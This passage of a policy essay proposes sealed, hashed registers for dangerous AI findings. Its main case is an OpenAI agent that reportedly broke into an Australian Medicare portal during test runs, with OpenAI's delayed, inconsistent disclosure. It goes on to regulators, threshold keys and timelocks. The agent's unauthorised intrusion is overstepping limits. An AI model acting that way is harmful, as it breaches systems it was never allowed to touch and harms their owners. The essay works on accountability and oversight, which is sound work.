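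An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal on 18 June, US time. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August, while reviewing old training and test runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister between those dates and the break-in did not come up. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

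It is still unclear how much OpenAI knew on 12 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, quotes him as saying the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests that OpenAI had been waiting for more information, but nobody outside the company can check how much it already had.

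OpenAI's accounts also differ on whether the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its email of 10 September, the company said its review had found no evidence of this. IT-Online's version of OpenAI's 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have discovered this after sending the email, or it may have used the word differently in the two documents. A less charitable reading is that the email played the incident down.

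A sealed entry could have narrowed these possibilities. Suppose OpenAI had hashed its internal write-up on 12 August, sent the hash to an outside registrar, and done the same with every later version. The inquiry could have asked for the versions in confidence, checked them against the hashes, and seen when the credentials first appeared in them. The first entry would have proved that OpenAI knew about the break-in by 12 August, but not that it had only just found out, since staff might have discussed it for a week before writing it up.

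OpenAI could not have sealed a finding before it noticed the break-in. An empty register for June and July would therefore look the same whether OpenAI had missed the break-in or had seen it and kept quiet.

Hashing the raw logs would help a little with this. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, but a hash tree over a billion logs has only 30 levels, so publishing one root a day would take little work. An investigator could then confirm that nobody had edited the log of the break-in and search the logs for an automatic alert that somebody ignored. But a log may go unread for months, so its hash is not evidence of what the staff knew.

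A hash would not have warned Services Australia, which couldn't fix the vulnerability until somebody described it. Developers should therefore be required to notify the victim as well as register the finding. Australia did not require them to notify victims. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a law, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

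### What the job requires

A registrar first needs legal authority to receive findings, including any that export-control law restricts. The restricted channel that US officials promised for the bird flu papers failed partly because no agency was both willing and legally able to run it.

A registrar also has to monitor its inbox. OpenAI's email reached an address for public tip-offs at 2.42 am, and Services Australia found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but even a better one would have needed staff on duty and a list of people to call.

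A less obvious problem is that public-records laws require many governments to release documents to anyone who asks unless an exemption applies. A developer will not deposit a working attack if officials can only say that it is probably exempt. Legislation should exempt the contents of a deposit but not the fact that it exists, so that the public can tell whether anyone is using the register.

If the registrar also acts as custodian, it needs secure storage and staff with the expertise to evaluate what developers deposit. Without such staff, it would issue a receipt even if a developer deposited an attack that doesn't work or transcripts from the wrong model.

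The registrar should not depend on the developer for money, access or future jobs. It also needs the power to open a deposit, or to compel the developer to open it, once the agreed trigger occurs.

### The EU AI Office

On paper, the European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them.

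Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta declined to sign, sets deadlines for these reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, counted from when it becomes aware that its model was involved. If a five-day limit had applied to the Medicare break-in, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 17 August.

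The Code also requires a model report, which explains how the developer assessed a model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model in the EU, but can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. It includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more.

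If 5 percent of the transcripts were faulty, a random sample of five would include a faulty one only 23 percent of the time. The developer also chooses the sample. The Office could choose its own if the developer had first sent it the root of a hash tree over all the transcripts.

Tying reports to release also misses some withheld findings. A developer that shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, never has to submit the model report. The evidence behind the decision may therefore stay with the developer, even though it could be more worrying than anything reported about released models.

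Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential and to protect trade secrets and security interests. They may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Deletion is sensible for ordinary supervision, but a sealed record may have to last for decades, so a deposit scheme would need a rule that makes preservation the purpose of holding the data.

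The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore compel a developer to reveal a finding it had committed to. Neither the Act nor the Code gives developers a way to lodge a sealed file or a hash and get a dated receipt. Signatories have to keep their own safety documentation for ten years after release, so each developer still holds the evidence about itself.

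### California's reports

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to a list of bills from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

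Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to the bill's digest, posted by Sidley. The statute's default interval is three months. This duty comes closer than the EU's model reports to covering withheld findings, because it applies before a model is released and even if it never is. If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra internally and assessed it for catastrophic risk, the state may already have a summary. But a summary contains the developer's conclusions, and the office would have to trust the developer about the evidence behind them.

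SB 53 protects confidentiality well. It exempts both kinds of report from the state's Public Records Act, which journalists used to obtain officials' emails about the botulinum strain. The office must also protect the reports on internal use from unauthorised access, and only staff with a specific need may see them.

But the law would probably not have helped Australia. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. An agent that reads files on a foreign statistics portal without hurting anyone doesn't clearly fit any of these. If the incident had qualified, the 15 days from 12 August would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

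The office has to review the incident reports that developers send, but the reporting section gives it no power to demand transcripts, code or weights. The section also has no provision for submitting hashes. A developer may file an amended report when it learns more. If the office kept every version with its date of receipt, it would have a record of how the developer's account changed, with dates that the developer did not control.

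Another part of SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they publish, for reasons such as cybersecurity and public safety, provided that they keep the unredacted text for five years. Outsiders cannot be sure that the text a developer later produces is the one it originally redacted. Adding one line to the redacted version, with a hash of the full document combined with a nonce, would fix this. It would also help the state's Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a law that forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. To prove that a statement was false when the developer made it, a prosecutor needs to know what the developer's internal documents contained at the time.

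From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not which developer reported what.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had to report under it in December 2026. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The department already takes 72-hour reports of cyberattacks from banks and insurers, so it should be better than Services Australia at recognizing an urgent message.

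The shorter deadline makes the starting date more important. A developer can investigate for a month before "determining" that an incident occurred and still report on time. If investigators deposited sealed copies of their notes as they worked, the office could later see whether the developer had delayed the decision to gain time. The reporting duty itself doesn't create such a deposit.

The audits in Illinois SB 315 could provide another route. An incident report contains only what the developer chose to write, but an auditor can examine the underlying files. If the auditor hashed those files at each visit and left the hash with a state agency, this would create a dated record at almost no extra cost. The developer could not then rewrite its test results between audits without detection. If an audit produces only a short opinion, with no list of the files examined, nobody will be able to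 check much later.

### Institutes that rely on agreement

Developers also share material voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the details they could not safely publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, considers what they could share before they train a model. His list includes the planned dates, the computing power, the expected capability level, and how much time and support outside testers will have.

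Belfield argues that early statements improve accountability because people can compare them with what the company did later. Companies may resist publishing them, since they could reveal a release date or a cost to competitors. A sealed entry would reduce this conflict. A lab could commit in January to the capability it expects and the safety threshold it will apply, keep both from its rivals, and open the entry when it releases or abandons the model.

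He also notes that the pieces of information can be checked against one another. A model's ability should be roughly predictable from the computing power and data used to train it, so if a company reports an enormous training run but expects a weak model, officials should ask why. One drawback of sealing the whole entry is that officials can't spot such a mismatch.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the best-qualified staff for this work. It tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so it can do much more with a deposited attack than store it. The Freedom of Information Act applies to AISI because it is part of a government department, but the Act has exemptions for information given in confidence and for national security.

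AISI works by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand a model or a document. It could already accept a sealed deposit if a developer offered one. But if it opened the deposit against the developer's wishes, the developer could refuse it access to the next model. Relying on developers for access makes AISI less independent, even if its staff are completely honest.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which writes standards and does not regulate AI companies. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release. Federal freedom-of-information law exempts classified material and confidential business information from disclosure. NIST has experience keeping records because it runs the National Vulnerability Database. It also operates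 a public source of random numbers, which an auditor could use to select transcripts.

Neither institute has a statutory role as a holder of sealed deposits, and the Seoul promise did not create one. The companies promised to share "as appropriate", which lets them decide when to share, the same discretion that caused the trouble in Australia.

### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare break-in. Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. However, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes weaker wording, in which the review tells the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government released the recommendations but not the review's findings.

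A new regulator would enforce the rules with what ministers call significant penalties. Developers would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly disclose rogue behaviour, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, but the length of the reporting period was still unclear in November.

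That protection would give a developer that reported late a reason to claim it had found the problem recently. Parliament could make the protection conditional on a sealed entry made on the day the developer first recorded the incident. A company could still delay the first record, but it would also have to keep evidence of the delay out of its emails and its engineers' notes.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the lab

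Private auditors avoid some of these difficulties. Public-records laws generally don't apply to them, and a contract can specify what they receive, when they receive it and when they may open it. The contract can also name a successor in case the firm closes. A developer could arrange this within weeks because it requires no new law.

The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, however, and a firm that depends on repeat business may be slow to open an embarrassing record. The auditor also has only the powers its contract gives it. Courts can order a private firm to hand over documents despite a confidentiality clause, so such a clause is weaker protection than a statutory exemption. If the auditor received payment in advance, as IBBIS did with its endowment, the developer would have less influence over it.

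An embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the lab with access similar to an employee's, could make a registrar's records more trustworthy. The evaluator could watch a test, hash the transcripts on the spot and send the hash to the registrar. The lab would have no chance to edit the transcripts before they were hashed, and only the hash would leave the lab. But the lab would still hold the transcripts and could later refuse to show them.

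The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| Body | What developers hand over | When | Way to lodge a sealed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Model reports and incident reports | By release, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report; 2 to 15 days for the listed incidents | None in the Act or Code |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days; every three months or on another reasonable schedule | None in SB 53 |
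| New York's planned office | Incident reports | 72 hours, from January 2027 | None in the reporting duty |
| AISI and CAISI | Whatever they agree with the developer | By agreement | None in statute |
| Australia's planned regulator | Incident reports and access for evaluation | Not yet fixed | None announced |
| Private auditors | Whatever the contract specifies | By contract | Only if the contract creates one |

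### When a government wants the attack for itself

A government that receives a working attack might use it. Intelligence agencies and militaries look for unpatched flaws that let them break into their targets' computers, and a register of these flaws would save them a lot of work.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter it published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose or withhold security flaws it knows about. An agency that learns of a new, unpublished flaw reports it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to object. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, an Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary.

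The board considers how widely people use the affected product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage an attack could do. It weighs these against what the government could gain from using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with other countries. If the board decides to disclose, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. The board reconsiders decisions to withhold each year.

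CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which sits on the board with the CIA and the Department of Defense. A developer that gave CAISI an unpatched attack could therefore reasonably ask whether it was also giving the attack to the CIA. California's office is outside the process, but SB 53 allows it to send incident reports to the federal government, though it must first strongly consider the risks to cybersecurity and public safety. The required reports need only a short description, so an agency would learn little from one about how to carry out an attack. If California started to accept attack code, the clause that allows this sharing would need a limit.

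The charter also recognises that agreements with companies or foreign partners can restrict what the government does with a flaw. A deposit agreement could therefore forbid any use except storage and testing. If poorly drafted, however, it could bind the government to silence without forbidding it to use the attack, and the vendor would never hear about the flaw.

For fixable flaws, the best reply to the objection is to tell the vendor before the registrar or at the same time, so that the government learns only of flaws the vendor already knows about and can start patching. This works well when vendors patch quickly, but much less well for the open-source flaws on Anthropic's ledger, most of which were still unpatched months after Anthropic reported them. A custodian with the full text of all those reports would have one of the world's best collections of leads on exploitable flaws.

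A legal ban on using deposits would also help, but outsiders could hardly verify that an intelligence agency obeyed it. That alone makes it seem unwise to let any national government hold a large stock of attacks on widely used software.

### Leaks, elections and borders

Governments also lose secrets. The NSA kept EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows, for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

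In a closer parallel, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required chemical plants to submit security plans and vulnerability assessments under an anti-terrorism programme. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, but CISA still held the documents in January 2024, when hackers got into the system that stored them. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any documents and said that it had encrypted the data. A statute that creates a custodian should also specify what happens to the deposits if the statute lapses.

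Control of the government can change before a deposit becomes safe to open. Belfield lists US Executive Order 14110 among existing duties to share information before training, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A later government might abolish a registrar, cut its staff until nobody can read the deposits, or open a disfavoured company's records early to embarrass it. Fixing the triggers in law and requiring court approval for any early opening would make abuse harder, though a legislature could still change the law.

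Foreign governments also have reason to doubt that a registrar in a developer's home country would inform them. OpenAI is an American company, and the break-in was in Australia. SB 53 allows California to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. The Seoul promise likewise refers to companies' "home governments", which for OpenAI means the American government. Even if OpenAI had promptly reported the break-in to an American registrar, Services Australia might not have heard about it.

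Requiring companies to deposit everything with every government would be worse. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. American officials would not want that ministry to hold a US lab's unpatched attacks, and Chinese officials would feel the same about a register in Washington holding a Chinese lab's. A country is more likely to let a foreign registrar certify the date of a dangerous finding than to let it hold the finding itself.

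### Keeping only the hashes

A registrar can avoid most of these dangers by holding only hashes while someone else holds the content. An agency couldn't use a hash to carry out an attack. If hackers copied the whole register, they would learn how many entries each developer had made and when. That might interest a competitor or an investor, but it would not help anyone break into a computer.

Hashes also greatly reduce the problem of trust between countries. A developer could send the same digest to registrars in Brussels, Sacramento and Canberra on the same day. The registrars would not have to trust one another, and a government that wanted to back-date or delete an entry would have to persuade all three.

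The custodian still faces the same risks from theft, court orders and changes of government. If the custodian is an intelligence agency, the objection that it could use the findings again applies in full. Splitting the decryption keys among several holders would reduce each holder's power, but they would still need rules for when to cooperate.

A registrar that holds only hashes also can't warn a victim or notice that two developers have found the same flaw, but it could ask for a little more information without taking on much risk. California already asks for a date and a short plain statement, and a similar form could include the type of finding, who needs to know about it, whether the developer has told them and when the entry should be opened. In the Medicare case, an entry reading "unauthorised access to an Australian government website, agency not yet notified" would have given an official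 a reason to contact the Australian government, while giving an attacker very little to work with.

The registrar would need a legal power to make the developer produce the document when the entry falls due, and to check it or send it to someone who can. The EU AI Office already has a broad power to demand documents, and California requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents. Adding a field for a digest to the existing forms would be a small change in both places, but it would not cover a finding that the developer never had to report.

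## A protocol assembled from the cases

None of the organisations in these cases did everything a convincing sealed record requires. Anthropic and Google published hashes but kept the power to open them. Microsoft let outsiders apply to examine its data but apparently never hashed it.

| Case | What the holder sealed | Who could open it | Trigger for opening | Who kept a register | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
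| Anthropic's April hashes | 15 documents | Anthropic | A patch, or 135 days after the report | Nobody; the hashes were in a blog post | All 15 still sealed on 17 July |
| Anthropic's ledger | One document per entry, 7,349 entries | Anthropic | A patch or a deadline, usually 90 days | Anthropic | At least 98 open by 2 November, many others past 90 days |
| Google's quantum circuits | Two circuits, with zero-knowledge proofs | Google | None | Nobody; an outside archive dated the paper | Others matched the circuits after 63 days |
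| Microsoft's toxin designs | No known hash; IBBIS holds the files | IBBIS, for approved researchers | An approved request | IBBIS handles requests | Unclear whether outsiders have tested the data |
| Bird flu papers | Nothing | Authors and journals | New advice from the US board | Nobody | Full publication after four to six months |
| Botulinum toxin | Nothing | The California laboratory | A working antitoxin | Nobody | Other laboratories found that an existing antitoxin worked |
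| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing announced | OpenAI | None announced | Nobody | Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account |
| Medicare break-in | Nothing | OpenAI | OpenAI's discretion | Nobody | The victim heard 29 days after OpenAI documented it |

The cases differ most in whether anyone outside could test the finding. The botulinum claim proved smaller than first reported once other laboratories had the strain, and Google's claim became much more believable once Schrottenloher had built similar circuits. A matching hash has not yet settled any of these disputes.

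The table also has no case in which an outside body listed the commitments and their due dates. Anthropic's ledger comes closest, but Anthropic runs it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that the company did not update the ledger between its launch and late August, and that its reveal dates are not the dates when entries became visible. If he is right, the Botan and FreeBSD details that Anthropic dates to 2 June probably reached readers in late August, after the 135-day limits for those flaws had passed. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws while its ledger showed 202 as fixed. Anthropic may have counted them differently, but an outside registrar would have had to explain the gap.

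### Seven steps

The following protocol, which nobody runs yet, combines the parts that worked in these cases with fixes for the parts that didn't.

1. Write the record. The developer describes the finding, the evidence and the reason for secrecy in enough detail for an expert to test the claim. A result about a model also needs a weight hash and the transcripts. Attack code and other dangerous parts go in separate files, so that the developer can open the rest without them.
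2. Add a nonce. Each file gets its own, and somebody outside the company holds a protected copy in case the developer loses it.
3. Hash it. The rules name the hash function and the exact file format, and the developer keeps the original bytes.
4. Obtain an independent timestamp. Two services are better than one, because one may close or sign a false date.
5. Enter it in a numbered register. An outside registrar gives the entry the developer's next number and publishes the type of finding, the trigger and the due date. A reader who sees entries 1 to 40 then knows that there are 40 to account for.
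6. Let qualified outsiders examine it, within 90 days for example. They check the documents against the hashes, test the claim, and try existing defences against it.
7. Open it or report why not. On the due date, the developer opens the record to the public or a restricted group, or the registrar publishes a reason for the delay and a new date.

A developer that finds a flaw must also warn whoever can fix it, without waiting for any of these steps.

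If Anthropic had registered its phone lock screen bypass this way in April, the public entry might have read "security bypass in a consumer device, manufacturer informed, due 20 August". By July, examiners would have tried the attack on a phone and announced whether it worked. If the manufacturer had needed longer, the registrar would have posted a new date in August.

Software for some of these steps exists in draft. nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, written for uses such as AI benchmarks, has the developer send the same hashes to several servers, and each server returns a signed receipt. The receipt gives the number of commitments the developer has made in the past hour and month, which would help expose someone who committed to every possible answer. A public random number then determines which items the developer should reveal, and anyone can see if one is missing.

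The draft would need changes for dangerous findings. It adds no nonce, so someone could guess the contents of a file with a short answer. By default the servers delete their data after a month, which is far too soon for a register. The specification's limit of about three seconds on how far a server could back-date a receipt also seems wrong. It relies on each receipt including a recent public random number, which proves only that the receipt was made after that number was published. A timestamp has to prove that the receipt was made no later than a certain moment. Old random numbers stay public, so a dishonest server could copy last year's number into a new receipt.

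### Who should be able to open a record

The opening right is the power to open a commitment or to compel someone else to open it. A developer that holds this right alone can refuse to use it, and if a single custodian holds it, one theft or careless employee can expose everything.

A threshold rule divides the right among several holders. The developer encrypts the document and its nonce, stores the encrypted file in several places, and splits the key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. The developer picks two random numbers, a and b, and hides the key k in

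q(x) = k + ax + bx².

Holder 1 receives q(1), holder 2 receives q(2), and so on. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can together compute the key as 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), and every other group of three has a similar formula. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some parabola through their two points.

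Spare key holders protect against a lost key. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers, held an election in which all three trustees had to supply a key to decrypt the result. One trustee lost his, and the association had to annul the election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). For the rerun it switched to a two-of-three rule. Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reports that it also promised clearer written procedures for trustees. But the new rule lets two trustees collude, which the original design was meant to prevent. One reader commenting on Schneier's post recommended three of five instead, since this tolerates two lost keys and still requires three people to collude.

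Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable when needed and a 2 percent chance of leaking its share, and that the holders are independent. The chance that at least three of the five are available is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The same calculation with 0.02 and 0.98 gives the chance that at least three leak.

| Rule | Chance that enough holders are available | Chance that enough holders leak |
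|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 90 percent | 2,000 in 100,000 |
| All three of three | 72.9 percent | 0.8 in 100,000 |
| Any two of three | 97.2 percent | 118 in 100,000 |
| Any three of five | 99.1 percent | 8 in 100,000 |

On these assumptions, three of five is about 250 times less likely to leak than one custodian and also more likely to be available.

Real holders are not independent, though. They may run the same software, answer to the same courts or depend on the same donor, and an impostor who fools one may fool three. For example, the League of Entropy is a group of companies and universities that jointly produce public random numbers with a threshold system called drand. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a serious flaw in the software its members used. The developers introduced the flaw in June 2024, and a member reported it in February 2025. The developers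 released a fix the next day and say that nobody had exploited the flaw on any major installation.

A small chance of a shared failure matters more than everything else in the calculation. A 1 percent chance that a single event exposes all five shares raises the overall chance of a leak from 8 to about 1,008 in 100,000, half the risk of using one custodian. The five holders should therefore be in different countries, use different software and have different funders. They should also practise on a harmless file every year, so that somebody notices a lost key while three good ones remain.

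Threshold opening doesn't protect the developer's own copy or stop the developer from depositing encrypted nonsense. To check the deposit, an examiner should watch the developer encrypt the registered documents, or have three holders decrypt it once under supervision.

### When an opening falls due

The event or date that makes an opening due is the reveal trigger. No single trigger suits all three kinds of finding.

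| Trigger | Flaw that someone can fix | Test result about a model | Knowledge that stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix shipped | Open publicly after users have had time to install it | Open the original scores when the developer says it has corrected the model | Rarely applies; a new defence prompts a review |
| Fixed deadline | Open publicly, unless examiners find that users are still exposed | Publish the scores, show the transcripts to auditors | Examiners review the secrecy |
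| Independent rediscovery | Open publicly once equivalent details are public | Open the matching results | Examiners compare the two versions in private |
| Use in a real attack | Give details to defenders at once | Give relevant transcripts to investigators | Give details to emergency responders |
| Legal demand | Open to the court or regulator | Open to the court or regulator | Open to cleared readers appointed by the court |
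| Developer relies on the finding in public argument | Examiners test the claim and publish a verdict | Publish the scores and let examiners test them | Examiners test the claim and publish a verdict |
| Developer closes or changes hands | Holders keep the key and the dates stand | Holders also secure the weights | Holders keep the key and the restrictions stand |

The usual rule is to wait a few weeks after a flaw is patched before publishing details. Trail of Bits, for example, promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to publish details 30 days after a patch if the vendor meets the 90-day deadline. Two triggers may conflict, as they did in Anthropic's April promise, which gave both an outer limit and "once it has been patched". The simplest solution is to make the opening due at the earliest trigger. Examiners could then postpone a public opening for a stated reason, but not their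 own access.

Comparing an independent rediscovery with the original finding requires a judge who can tolerate small differences, as the near-match with Google's circuits showed. Rediscovery also happens more often than a developer might expect. Garrity counted 18 opened ledger entries for flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. As with the Temporal flaw, only a hash published before the patch would show that Anthropic had not learned of the flaw from the patch.

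The reliance trigger applies when a company uses a secret finding to persuade people, a case the other triggers miss. The company might cite the finding to support a new law, reassure investors or explain why customers should pay for restricted access, and then decline to discuss it for safety reasons. It could stay silent for as long as the other triggers allowed, but once it cited the finding in this way, examiners would have, say, 30 days to check the specific claim. Anthropic would have had to show examiners the list of flaws when it told the public about thousands of severe ones.

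If a developer closes or is sold, all its informal promises can end at once. A buyer should take on every open entry with its original date. In a bankruptcy, the holders need a legal right to keep the encrypted files, and somebody has to pay to store model weights that an auditor may want to test. The developer could prepay for that storage when it registers the finding.

### Deadlines that nobody can stop

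A developer can also enforce a deadline automatically with timelock encryption, which locks a file so that the key becomes available only on a set date. The League of Entropy signs a numbered message at regular intervals, and its signature on a future message can serve as the key. That signature does not exist yet, and the League's members would have to collude to produce it early.

In January 2023 the security firm Kudelski Security, which ran one of the League's computers, timelocked a real vulnerability report that it had already sent to the vendor. The report described a problem the firm had found while auditing the timelock software. Pelissier (2023) published the encrypted text in *Announcing a timelocked responsible disclosure* and wrote that nobody, "not even the author", could prevent its release on 23 February. The report became readable on that date, according to Kudelski Security's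 *Releasing a timelocked responsible disclosure* (2023).

The disclose.io project is building a vault for reports of this kind. Its *Documentation* describes a recommended deadline, when a server tries to publish the report, and a hard deadline that nobody can move. The suggested hard deadline is 120 days for an ordinary web application and 270 days for a medical device. The vault is an experimental early version that accepts only invented reports, and it can't yet extend even the recommended deadline safely.

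The documentation describes the vault's limits. The timelock releases only a key, so if nobody kept the encrypted file, nothing becomes public on the release date. If too many League members shut down, the file stays locked. The vault also does not check whether a report is true.

A timelock would suit a flaw in a product from a large vendor that tends to ignore deadlines. It would have been a bad choice for the open-source flaws on Anthropic's ledger, because hundreds of attacks would have become public while volunteers were still working on the patches. It is an even worse choice for knowledge that stays dangerous. The League's signatures also use elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could unlock a saved file before its release date.

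### Closed openings

A pathogen recipe may never be safe to publish, but a few qualified people can open the record, test the claim and publish a verdict. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has done a small version of this. Anthropic had removed some passages from its public report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR read the full text and published its opinion on how much the company had cut and whether its stated reasons were sound. It also tried to mark each place where a conclusion depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

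METR had reviewed an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in the same way, with access to both the redacted and full drafts (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended the approach to non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says this involved more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations. The companies took part voluntarily, so they could presumably decline next time.

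A hash would identify the exact text that such a review covers. METR (2026) lists separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and readers have to trust that each review refers to the right version. In a closed opening, the reviewers would quote the register number in their verdict and confirm that the document matched its hash.

In their verdict, the examiners should then state whether they repeated the result or only read about it, and how much more an attacker could do with the finding than with public tools. They should also say whether existing defences work, whether secrecy is still justified, who paid them, and how long they had. The developer may ask them to remove a dangerous detail, but it must not be able to block or rewrite their conclusion.

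The panel should also publish its disagreements. When the US biosecurity board voted 12 to 6 on Fouchier's bird flu paper, the reasons on both sides were more informative than approval alone would have been. If a finding could stay dangerous for decades, a new panel should review it every few years, because attackers' tools and the defences against them will change.

### Sealing a running log

The date of a register entry can reveal information. If a lab that rarely registers anything adds an entry two days after it starts testing a new model, competitors and attackers can guess what the entry is about. The lab can avoid this by sealing its log at regular times, whether or not the log has anything new in it.

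At the end of each day, the lab puts that day's entries in a hash tree and publishes

Rₙ = H(Rₙ₋₁ ‖ Tₙ ‖ rₙ),

where Rₙ₋₁ is the previous day's published value, Tₙ is the root of today's tree and rₙ is a new nonce. On a quiet day the tree contains only random filler, and the published value looks like any other. Because each value depends on the one before, the lab can't quietly change an old day without changing every day after it. Outsiders can see if a day is missing. If the entries carry serial numbers, an auditor who sees numbers 411 and 413 can ask for 412.

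The registrar can likewise number new entries as they arrive but publish them once a month. An entry in the monthly list could give the date when staff first recorded the finding in the log.

A participant in a forum discussion about logging AI agents' activity suggested a much faster version. The company would publish a short signed value every 50 milliseconds, committing it to the current state of a private log without revealing the log's size or whether anything new had happened. After an incident, it would release the relevant entries with a zero-knowledge proof that the log had contained them and that no entries had been changed or removed. The participant took the design from a ChatGPT answer, and the discussion includes no test of it.

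Another participant worried that publishing one hash per agent run would show how much AI labour a company was using. A dip in the number of hashes when staff went home would also suggest how closely people supervised the agents. Publishing at fixed intervals solves both problems. The participant also feared that the archive would become a valuable target if someone broke the hash function. That seems less serious, because a 32-byte hash is far too short to contain a long transcript, although a break could make old records easier to forge.

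Twenty values a second comes to about 1.7 million a day. An investigator might want that precision for an agent that can break into a website in seconds, but a daily value is enough for findings that people take days to write up. The lab can also hide the size of each day's log without a zero-knowledge proof by padding every tree to 65,536 places. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November, few enough to fit in a single day's tree. A daily log would have covered the thousands of candidates that have no entry on the ledger.

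### Objections to taking part

A register might tell attackers where to look, as Google's announcement did for its circuits. Gidney thinks that this attention could increase the number of people working on a problem in a small field a hundredfold. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework, to show how much it helps to assume that a solution exists. But the public entry for Google's circuits could have read "improved attack on a widely used system", without the exact numbers that gave competitors a target. A daily log reveals even less. The objection remains strong against a developer that also announces its finding in detail, which no register can prevent.

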